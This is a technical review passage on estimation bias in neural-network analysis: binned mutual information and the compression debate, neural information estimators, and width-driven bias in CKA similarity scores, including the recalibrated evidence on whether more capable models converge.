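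Adaptive bins prevent a simple change of scale from looking like compression, but they don't make the true mutual information vary. For tanh networks, a falling estimate is still evidence of clustering rather than lost information. Geiger (*On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, 2020) also finds these results especially hard to interpret, because the bins become narrower wherever activations accumulate.

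Lorenzen and colleagues avoided the problem by building the bins into the network. During training, they rounded every activation to one of 256 levels and passed only the rounded value to the next layer. Later layers therefore received no detail finer than the bins, and the information could be calculated exactly by counting. They also repeated the earlier experiments with ordinary networks and different numbers of bins.

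| How the activations were divided | Hidden layers with tanh | Hidden layers with ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 30 equal bins, rerun by Lorenzen and colleagues | Compression in every layer | Estimates that violate the data-processing inequality |
| 100 equal bins, rerun by Lorenzen and colleagues | Compression in the layers that could be told apart | No compression |
| Adaptive bins, Chelombiev and colleagues | Compression on average | Compression in some networks, but not on average |
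| 256 levels built into the network | Compression in the last hidden layer only | No compression |

The exact calculation partly supports both sides. Compression occurred in the last tanh layer and in the output layer of both kinds of network, so it was not purely an artifact of binning the activations afterward. But ReLU hidden layers need not show compression, as Saxe and colleagues had argued. Lorenzen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not settle the dispute, since the result depends on the network.

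Rounding also changes the network itself. With only 16 levels, the results looked more like the binned estimates, but the networks fitted the data less well, which suggests that coarse bins discard distinctions the original networks use. Larger networks that classified handwritten digits with over 95% accuracy lost almost no information before the last layer, even with 256 levels. Good performance therefore does not require compression in the hidden layers.

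### How much of the dispute was about sample size

The main experiment had no sampling error. The data set contained all 4,096 possible 12-bit inputs, and the researchers used all of them to compute the mutual information, so the observed frequencies were the true ones. Lorenzen and colleagues explicitly leave finite-sample uncertainty out of their discussion.

Geiger reviewed 20 studies of this kind. Six found compression, five did not and nine had mixed results. He argues that values from different estimators are not comparable, and that many of the apparent contradictions are therefore superficial.

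Sample size can matter when the inputs are images, because a data set contains only a small fraction of the possible images. In a wide layer, almost every image falls into its own bin, so the plug-in estimates reach their maximum values, log₂ N for information about the input and the label entropy for information about the label. For handwritten digits, this maximum may be close to the true information about the label, since most digits are legible, but random labels would give the same estimate.

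Excessive smoothing causes the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Geiger cites a network that recognized digits with a reported accuracy of 96.93%, although the estimated information between its last layer and the label was only about 1 bit. Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, implies that this accuracy on ten equally common digits requires at least 3.0 bits. The estimator replaced each activation with a Gaussian bump, and the bumps were probably too wide to separate the digits.

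Adding noise to the network gives the mutual information a meaningful value, but estimating it takes many samples. The theorem proved by Goldfeld and colleagues required 4 billion samples for an error of about 0.8 nats in one experiment. They used 4 million after checking that more samples did not change the result. Their theorem also shows that the required number grows exponentially with the layer's width.

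### Information about a label across layers

A feed-forward network computes each layer from the previous one. By the data-processing inequality,

I(label; layer 1) ≥ I(label; layer 2) ≥ I(label; layer 3) ≥ …

A later layer can't contain more information about the label than an earlier one, even in a noisy network. This requires that everything reaching the later layer pass through the earlier one, so the argument doesn't apply if a connection bypasses the earlier layer.

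In a language model, the activation at one token position is only part of a layer. Attention copies information between positions, so the activation at that position in the next layer also depends on activations at other positions. Suppose 48 prompts all have the same length and end in a question mark. Before the first attention step, the activation at the question mark is identical for every prompt and carries zero bits about the label. A few layers later it may carry the full 1 bit, which was already present at the positions of the earlier words. An increase at a single position can therefore be real, and indicates when the information arrives there.

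If the estimate rises from one whole layer to the next, the true information has not increased. The label may have become easier to extract, which probe accuracy and V-information measure, or the rise may be an artifact of the estimator. Geiger describes a network in which the estimated information about the input was lower in a layer of two units than in the next layer, which had twelve. With 30 bins per unit, for example, the estimate cannot exceed 9.8 bits for two units but could reach 59 bits for twelve, given enough inputs. Sampling bias can have the same effect, because it inflates plug-in estimates more in wider layers.

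In *From Seeds to Semantics*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) faced the same problem with diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image over many steps. Their models were deterministic, so the initial noise determined the final image and the label a classifier would give it. They proved that the full state at every step contains the same amount of information about the label, equal to the label's entropy. So they trained probes to predict the label at different steps and measured how much information the predictions contained about it.

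The probes became more accurate as the image formed. For the tenth of small photographs that the classifier labeled most confidently, accuracy rose from 47% on the initial noise to 57% halfway through and 98% at the end, compared with a chance level of 10%. This increase shows that the label became easier to extract.

### The chance level is not zero

The bias formula for counted responses also applies to a probe's predictions, even on held-out samples. Chen and colleagues point out that with K possible labels and N test samples, predictions unrelated to the labels give an average estimate of about (K − 1)²/(2N) nats. They divide the information by the entropy of the label, so a perfect prediction scores 1. On this scale, the chance level for ten balanced labels is about 17.6/N, or 0.018 with 1,000 test samples, and they compare their results with this level rather than with zero. When they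 shuffled the labels of the small photographs, accuracy fell to 10.03% and the normalized information was close to zero.

The formula doesn't contain D, because the probe has already reduced the activation to one of K predictions. Chance information can be much larger when an analyst bins the units directly. Suppose two unrelated units are each divided into 8 bins and there are 150 samples. The formula gives

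(8 − 1)(8 − 1)/(2 × 150) = 49/300 ≈ 0.16 nats,

or about 0.24 bits. That is 8% of the highest possible value, ln 8. The 64 combinations have only 2.3 samples each on average, so the formula is slightly too low. If all bins are equally likely, the exact average is 0.19 nats.

An analyst who examined every pair among 100 such units would get 4,950 estimates averaging about 0.19 nats, and could easily conclude that the whole network was weakly connected. Shuffling one unit's values across the samples would show that the estimates were no higher than chance. Using three bins per unit would lower the chance level to about 0.013 nats, but would also hide finer dependence. With eight bins, reducing the chance level to 0.01 nats would take about 2,450 samples.

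### Discrete codes for language-model states

Binning every unit is impractical for a language model, whose activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, instead trained a network to compress groups of activations into discrete codes. They counted how often pairs of codes occurred together and computed the plug-in estimate of mutual information from those counts. If activations before the model starts its answer share information with activations at later tokens, the model may have prepared for those tokens.

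In text generated from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell quickly with distance, which suggests little planning. In tasks that required looking further ahead, the early activations retained information about later tokens. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues rely only on comparisons within the same experiment and do not treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

One analysis of web text used 1,024 codes for blocks of earlier activations and 64 for activations in the final layer. If all combinations are possible, the bias in the mutual information estimate is about 1,023 × 63/(2N ln 2), or 46,500/N bits, where N is the number of samples. With a million samples, the bias is about 0.05 bits, and reducing it to 0.01 bits would take about 4.6 million.

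The paper describes a Panzeri–Treves correction for finite-sample bias, but its appendix adds the correction term instead of subtracting it. If the code does the same, the correction doubles the bias.

The mistake probably has little effect on their results. Most of the reported values are uncorrected, and they found that the plug-in, "corrected" and Paninski estimates were essentially identical, which they attribute to very large samples. Since adding the term made no visible difference, subtracting it wouldn't have either.

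Bias could matter more if the same method were used with fewer samples. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide each value by the largest in the comparison. If the true values were 1 bit and 0 bits, and both estimates were 0.05 bits too high, the second would appear to be about 5% of the first. A curve of information against distance would then level off above zero, as if the model were planning indefinitely far ahead.

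The codes introduce another source of error. The compression network learns to reconstruct the activations, so it may ignore a direction that varies little but predicts a later token. By the data-processing inequality, two codes can share no more information than the activations they came from. The compression network is also a trained model, although Ustaomeroglu and colleagues argue that their method avoids the artifacts of trained probes. If the network compresses one layer better than another, the difference can look like a difference in information.

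### Neural estimators with thousands of dimensions

Neural estimators don't need discrete codes, because their critics work directly with continuous activations. In *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (November 2026), Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi audited this approach for protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences. In an earlier study, they had tested whether one such model, ESM-2, loses information about interactions among three or four mutations faster than information about one or two. The original difference was −0.107, but a replication with the same code, data and random seeds gave −0.017.

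Much of the instability came from the statistic, which divided the last layer's estimate by the highest of the noisy estimates from all layers. Some individual estimates were also unstable. In one case, the same program with the same seed gave −0.064 nats on one computer and +0.623 on another. When the critics were already trained and only the method of forming mismatched test pairs changed, one method gave estimates about 70% to 74% as large as the alternatives.

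The audit also included a test with a known answer. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues generated artificial data from the formula

R = gEu + η,

where E is a single Gaussian number with variance 1, u is a fixed direction of length 1, g is the strength of the signal and η is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every dimension. R stands in for the activation. They used 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions to match two other protein models, ProtT5 and ESM-1v, but no activations from either. There were 7,352 training samples, 245 validation samples and 613 test samples.

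The true information is ½ ln(1 + g²), or 0.589 nats for g = 1.5. The table shows the average estimates from three sets of simulated data.

| Estimator | 4,096 dimensions (nats) | 5,120 dimensions (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.140 | 0.118 |
| MINE with all scores clipped | 0.170 | 0.130 |
| SMILE | 0.151 | 0.118 |
| Critic given the true direction | 0.582 | 0.550 |

The three ordinary critics recovered only 20% to 29% of the information, and 10% to 14% with a weaker signal (g = 1). Their estimates for unrelated data were within about 0.001 nats of zero, so they underestimated real dependence without producing false positives. The critic that was given the true direction recovered 98.7% with 4,096 dimensions and 93.3% with 5,120. Giving it the direction also reduced its input to a single number, so the test doesn't show whether the ordinary critics failed because they had to find the direction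 or because they had so many inputs.

The general limits on estimating large amounts of information do not explain the failure, since ln N is 8.9 nats for 7,352 samples, far above 0.589. A low latent dimension was also not enough to make the estimate accurate. Abdelaleem and colleagues obtained accurate estimates with ten latent variables and 256 pairs, but the 500 numbers on each side of their data were all functions of those ten variables. Here, only one underlying variable carries the dependence, and the other 4,095 directions contain independent noise that a critic can memorize.

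The samples contained enough information to find the direction approximately. An analyst who knew the relationship was linear could multiply each R by its E and average the results. The squared error of this average is about D/N, or 0.56 with 4,096 dimensions, compared with a squared signal of 2.25. On new samples, the estimated direction would preserve about 0.52 nats, or 87% of the information. Much of the critics' shortfall therefore comes from having to learn the form of the relationship as well as the direction, or from how they were trained.

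The estimates also differed between the two widths, although the true information was the same. With the stronger signal, all three ordinary critics gave lower average estimates at 5,120 dimensions than at 4,096. With the weaker signal, two of the three gave higher averages at 5,120, so the test showed no consistent effect of width. Even so, the variation means that a difference of a few hundredths of a nat between two layers or models could come entirely from the estimator.

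For the real activations, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues also used ridge regression, which always gives the same result on the same data. In ESM-2, it explained 98% of the held-out variance in the effects of single mutations and 82% for interactions among all four. If the single-mutation effects were Gaussian, 98% would imply about 2 nats of information, whereas MINE estimated about 1 nat near the end of the network. The effects may be far from Gaussian, so this comparison is only suggestive. The random split also did not keep related protein variants on the same side, which may have raised the regression scores.

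## Reanalysis of similarity scores between networks

Researchers also compare two networks directly by giving both the same inputs and scoring how similar their activations are. The most common score increases with the number of dimensions, even if the networks have nothing in common. Correcting for this has weakened a published trend in which more capable models seemed to become more alike.

### Centered kernel alignment

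Two networks can have different numbers of units, so an analyst can't compare them unit by unit. *Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) instead compares which inputs each network treats as similar. The analyst subtracts each unit's average over the N inputs, then makes an N × N table for each network with the dot product of every pair of activations. A dot product is large if two activations point in the same direction. If K and L are the two tables,

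CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum covers all pairs of inputs i and j. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional. Rotating a network's activations or multiplying them all by a constant doesn't change it.

Apart from a constant, the numerator is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a measure of statistical dependence. With dot products, it equals the sum of the squared covariances between every unit in one network and every unit in the other, so it detects only linear dependence. If the dot product is replaced with a nonlinear similarity function, or *kernel*, HSIC can detect other kinds.

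Sample covariances between unrelated units are rarely exactly zero, and once squared, positive and negative errors no longer cancel. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) calculate in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that for D₁ and D₂ unrelated units of variance 1, the squares sum to D₁D₂/(N − 1) on average. The same D₁D₂ chance covariances cause the bias in Gaussian information estimates.

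### Unrelated activations can score 0.8

Suppose two networks each have D units that contain only independent Gaussian noise of variance 1. The dot product of an activation with itself is about D in both networks, so the N diagonal entries add about ND² to the numerator of CKA. The other entries are unrelated and add about zero. The denominator contains the same ND², plus about N² squared dot products between different activations, which average D each. Therefore

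CKA ≈ ND² / (ND² + N²D) = D/(N + D).

With 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs, the score for unrelated activations is 0.8. With 48 prompts it is 0.99, and lowering it to 0.01 would take about 400,000 inputs. For networks of different widths, the formula becomes 1/√[(1 + N/D₁)(1 + N/D₂)].

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) simulated this case in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. They compared 1,024 samples of noise in 1,024 units with 1,024 samples of noise in 10 to 250,000 units. The formula gives 0.07 for 10 units, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.71 for 250,000, and the simulated score also rose steeply with the number of units. The score can't exceed 0.71 here because the first network has only as many units as samples. It approaches 1 only if both networks have far more units than samples.

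In the derivation, the whole error comes from the diagonal entries, which compare each input with itself and are therefore high whether or not the networks agree. Debiased CKA sets these entries to zero and adjusts the centering to match, which gives unbiased estimates of HSIC in both the numerator and the denominator. In the simulation, its score stayed near zero at every width.

### Brain recordings with the pictures shuffled

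Murphy and colleagues also compared two image-recognition networks with fMRI recordings of three people looking at 720 pictures. When they shuffled the brain responses across pictures, ordinary CKA hardly fell, while debiased CKA fell to zero. With the correct matching, debiased CKA was small but positive for several visual areas, and it reproduced an earlier finding that early visual areas resemble early network layers and later areas resemble later layers. For magnetic recordings of brain activity (MEG), debiased CKA showed no similarity even with the correct matching, while ordinary CKA gave the same positive score for matched and shuffled data.

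Shuffled recordings and pure noise of the same size had different scores under ordinary CKA. Murphy and colleagues suspect that ordinary CKA responds to some general pattern in brain activity. A simpler explanation is that correlated units have fewer effective dimensions. The *participation ratio* measures this:

γ = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where the λ are the variances along the principal directions. It equals D if the variance is the same in every direction, and 1 if all the variation lies along a single line. Replacing D with γ in the formula gives the approximate chance level for correlated units. Two unrelated networks with 4,096 units each but a participation ratio of 50 would score about 0.05 with 1,024 inputs, not 0.8. One of the controls supports this explanation: noise with the same mean and standard deviation as each recorded unit, but no correlations between units, scored like plain noise.

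### Recording only some of the units

Debiased CKA can be far too low if the recorded units are a small sample of a larger population. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that its average is roughly the true CKA multiplied by

1/√[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/D₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/D₂)],

where D₁ and D₂ are the numbers of recorded units, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the participation ratios of the full populations. The error comes from the denominator, which compares each sample of units with itself. Every unit matches itself perfectly, so the denominator is too large. This is the diagonal problem again, with units in place of inputs.

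In one simulation by Chun and colleagues, two populations were perfectly aligned and had a participation ratio of 300. With 200 units from each, the formula gives a debiased CKA of 0.40 instead of 1. The estimator they derived also removes each unit's match with itself, and it recovered the true value even from small samples of units.

They then tested the new estimate on recordings from two monkeys. Separate sets of electrodes in the same brain region of one animal should have a CKA near 1. The new estimate stayed close to 1, while the older ones were much lower and depended on the number of electrodes. Between the two animals, the new estimate was about 0.6 for the primary visual cortex, 0.45 for V4 (an intermediate area) and 0.3 for the inferior temporal cortex (a later area). An image network's low similarity to the inferior temporal cortex is less of a failure than it seems, because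 the two monkeys also differ more there.

Chun and colleagues also dispute Murphy and colleagues' view that debiasing makes areas of different sizes comparable. That holds only if the true similarity is zero. Murphy and colleagues had an average of 997 measurement points in the primary visual cortex and 112 in one face-selective area. If both areas had a participation ratio of 100, the debiased score would be lowered by about 5% in the visual cortex and 27% in the face-selective area.

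An analyst can usually record every unit in a layer of an artificial network, so this correction is often unnecessary. It can even be misleading. In Gröger and colleagues' simulations of networks with a partly shared signal, Chun and colleagues' estimator stayed near its maximum while debiased CKA was much lower. The two scores measure different things, because Chun and colleagues treat the units as a sample from a larger population.

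### Do better models become more alike?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models and found that the activations of the two kinds of model became more similar as the models became more capable.

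More capable models usually have more units, which raises the chance level of CKA. If the activations were unrelated spherical noise, a vision model with 1,024 units would score 0.50 against a language model with 1,024 units and 0.67 against one with 8,192, given 1,024 inputs. Real activations have lower chance levels, but when Gröger and colleagues compared vision models from the same family on 1,024 images, the score needed to exceed chance still rose with the models' combined width (correlation 0.88).

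The share of *nearest neighbors* that two networks have in common is much less sensitive to width. For each input, the analyst finds the k inputs with the closest activations in each network and calculates what fraction of them appear in both sets. In unrelated networks, each neighbor in one has a probability of k/(N − 1) of also being a neighbor in the other, where N is the number of inputs. With k = 10 and N = 1,024, the chance level is about 1% for any number of units.

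### The best of many layer pairs

Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reported the highest score. A language model with 32 layers and a vision model with 24 have 768 layer pairs, and deeper models have more. Taking the maximum raises the score even when the two models' representations are unrelated, just as choosing the best layer does for a probe. If chance scores have the same mean and standard deviation σ for every pair, the expected maximum over M pairs exceeds that mean by at most roughly σ√(2 ln M), or 3.6σ for 768 pairs.

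Gröger and colleagues confirmed the increase with simulated networks of 2 to 128 layers, each with eight times as many units as inputs. But σ is tiny for spherical noise. By a rough calculation, with 8,192 units and 1,024 inputs, the best of 16,384 pairs would score only about 0.001 above a chance level of 0.89. Selection matters more if layers have different chance levels, because the maximum can then come from the pair with the highest chance level.

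To correct for width and selection together, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order for all its layers, and find the highest score over all layer pairs. They repeat this at least 200 times. The threshold τ is the 95th percentile of these maxima together with the original one, and the calibrated score is

(original maximum − τ)/(1 − τ),

or zero if the original maximum is below τ. If the original maximum is 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, for example, the calibrated score is 0.20. Calibrating every layer pair separately and then taking the maximum still produced inflated scores in the simulation.

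### The trend before and after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison using 1,024 image–caption pairs and 204 pairs of models. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language model's capability. Procrustes similarity measures how closely one set of activations fits another after the best rotation. Gröger and colleagues computed it for only 48 of the model pairs.

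| Similarity score | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbors, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Shared neighbors, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The models, data and scores were the same before and after calibration, so the calibration alone accounts for the change. This is the clearest case of a bias correction changing a published trend. By contrast, sampling error played little part in the dispute over compression.

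Gröger and colleagues conclude that more capable models increasingly represent the same inputs as neighbors, but that their overall geometry does not become more similar. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A central part of Huh and colleagues' original evidence still holds, because it was also based on shared neighbors.

The remaining correlation of 0.45 could reflect a weaker trend or none. The 204 pairs include only 12 language models, and with 12 independent points a correlation must exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the 5% level.

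All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance, with both CKA and shared neighbors, so the calibration also doesn't imply that the similarity itself was an illusion. This result counts against the suggestion in *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, that the reported alignment may partly reflect spurious correlations. The calibration does cast doubt on whether global similarity increases with capability.

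Gröger and colleagues also report that different models place the same inputs close together, but at different distances. Part of their evidence is that CKA with a very narrow kernel showed no similarity after calibration. This is weak evidence, because such a kernel assigns near-zero similarity to almost every pair of different activations. Both models' similarity matrices are then nearly diagonal, which leaves little to compare.

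### Objections to the calibration

Debiased CKA already removes the effect of width on the chance level of a single layer pair, yet the correlation was still 0.65. It disappeared only after Gröger and colleagues calibrated the maximum over layers. Did selecting the maximum produce the remaining trend, or did the calibration remove a real increase?

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the calibration may have removed a real trend with model size. It compares the highest original score with the highest shuffled score, which can come from different layer pairs. Suppose one pair scores 0.40 with a chance level of 0.05, and another scores 0.38 with a chance level of 0.35. The shuffled maximum is then about 0.35, so the calibrated score is only about 0.08, whereas calibrating the first pair alone would give 0.37. If larger models have more layers with high chance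 levels, their calibrated scores will fall even if the real similarity does not. The calibration is still a valid test of whether two models are related at all, but it is a poor measure of how similar they are.

For the LLaMA-1 language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from the features of each model separately. When they instead compared layers at a fixed position, either in the middle or at the end, calibration did not change the direction of CKA's trend with size. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. LLaMA-1 has only four sizes, so neither correlation would be strong evidence on its own.

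*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) also defends a form of global convergence. It connects all the inputs in each network by a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length that joins every input. After the same calibration, more capable models still generally had a larger share of links in common. The trend became progressively weaker when the links also had to have similar lengths. This is better evidence for the claim that models agree more on neighbors than on distances than the narrow kernel is.

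The tree is less global than it sounds, though, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the shared links, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbor score with k = 1.

The overlap between nearest neighbors also depends on sample size, but for a different reason. *Back into Plato's Cave*, another 2026 study, found that the overlap collapsed on larger sets of inputs when k stayed the same. With k = 10, the neighbors are the closest 1% of 1,000 inputs but the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so the larger set tests agreement on much finer distinctions. Shi and colleagues found that the overlap stayed nearly stable in several comparisons when k grew in proportion to N. The collapse therefore comes at least partly from a change in what the score measures.

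### Why probe accuracies are a separate question

These results do not show that held-out probe accuracies are inflated. CKA compares two sets of activations on the same inputs, with no held-out data, so chance covariances count as similarity. In this respect it is more like training accuracy than held-out accuracy. Fitting chance covariances does not help a probe on new samples, and for a signal of fixed strength, extra noisy dimensions lower its held-out accuracy. Greater width alone is therefore unlikely to explain a larger model's higher held-out score, though a search over more layers could.
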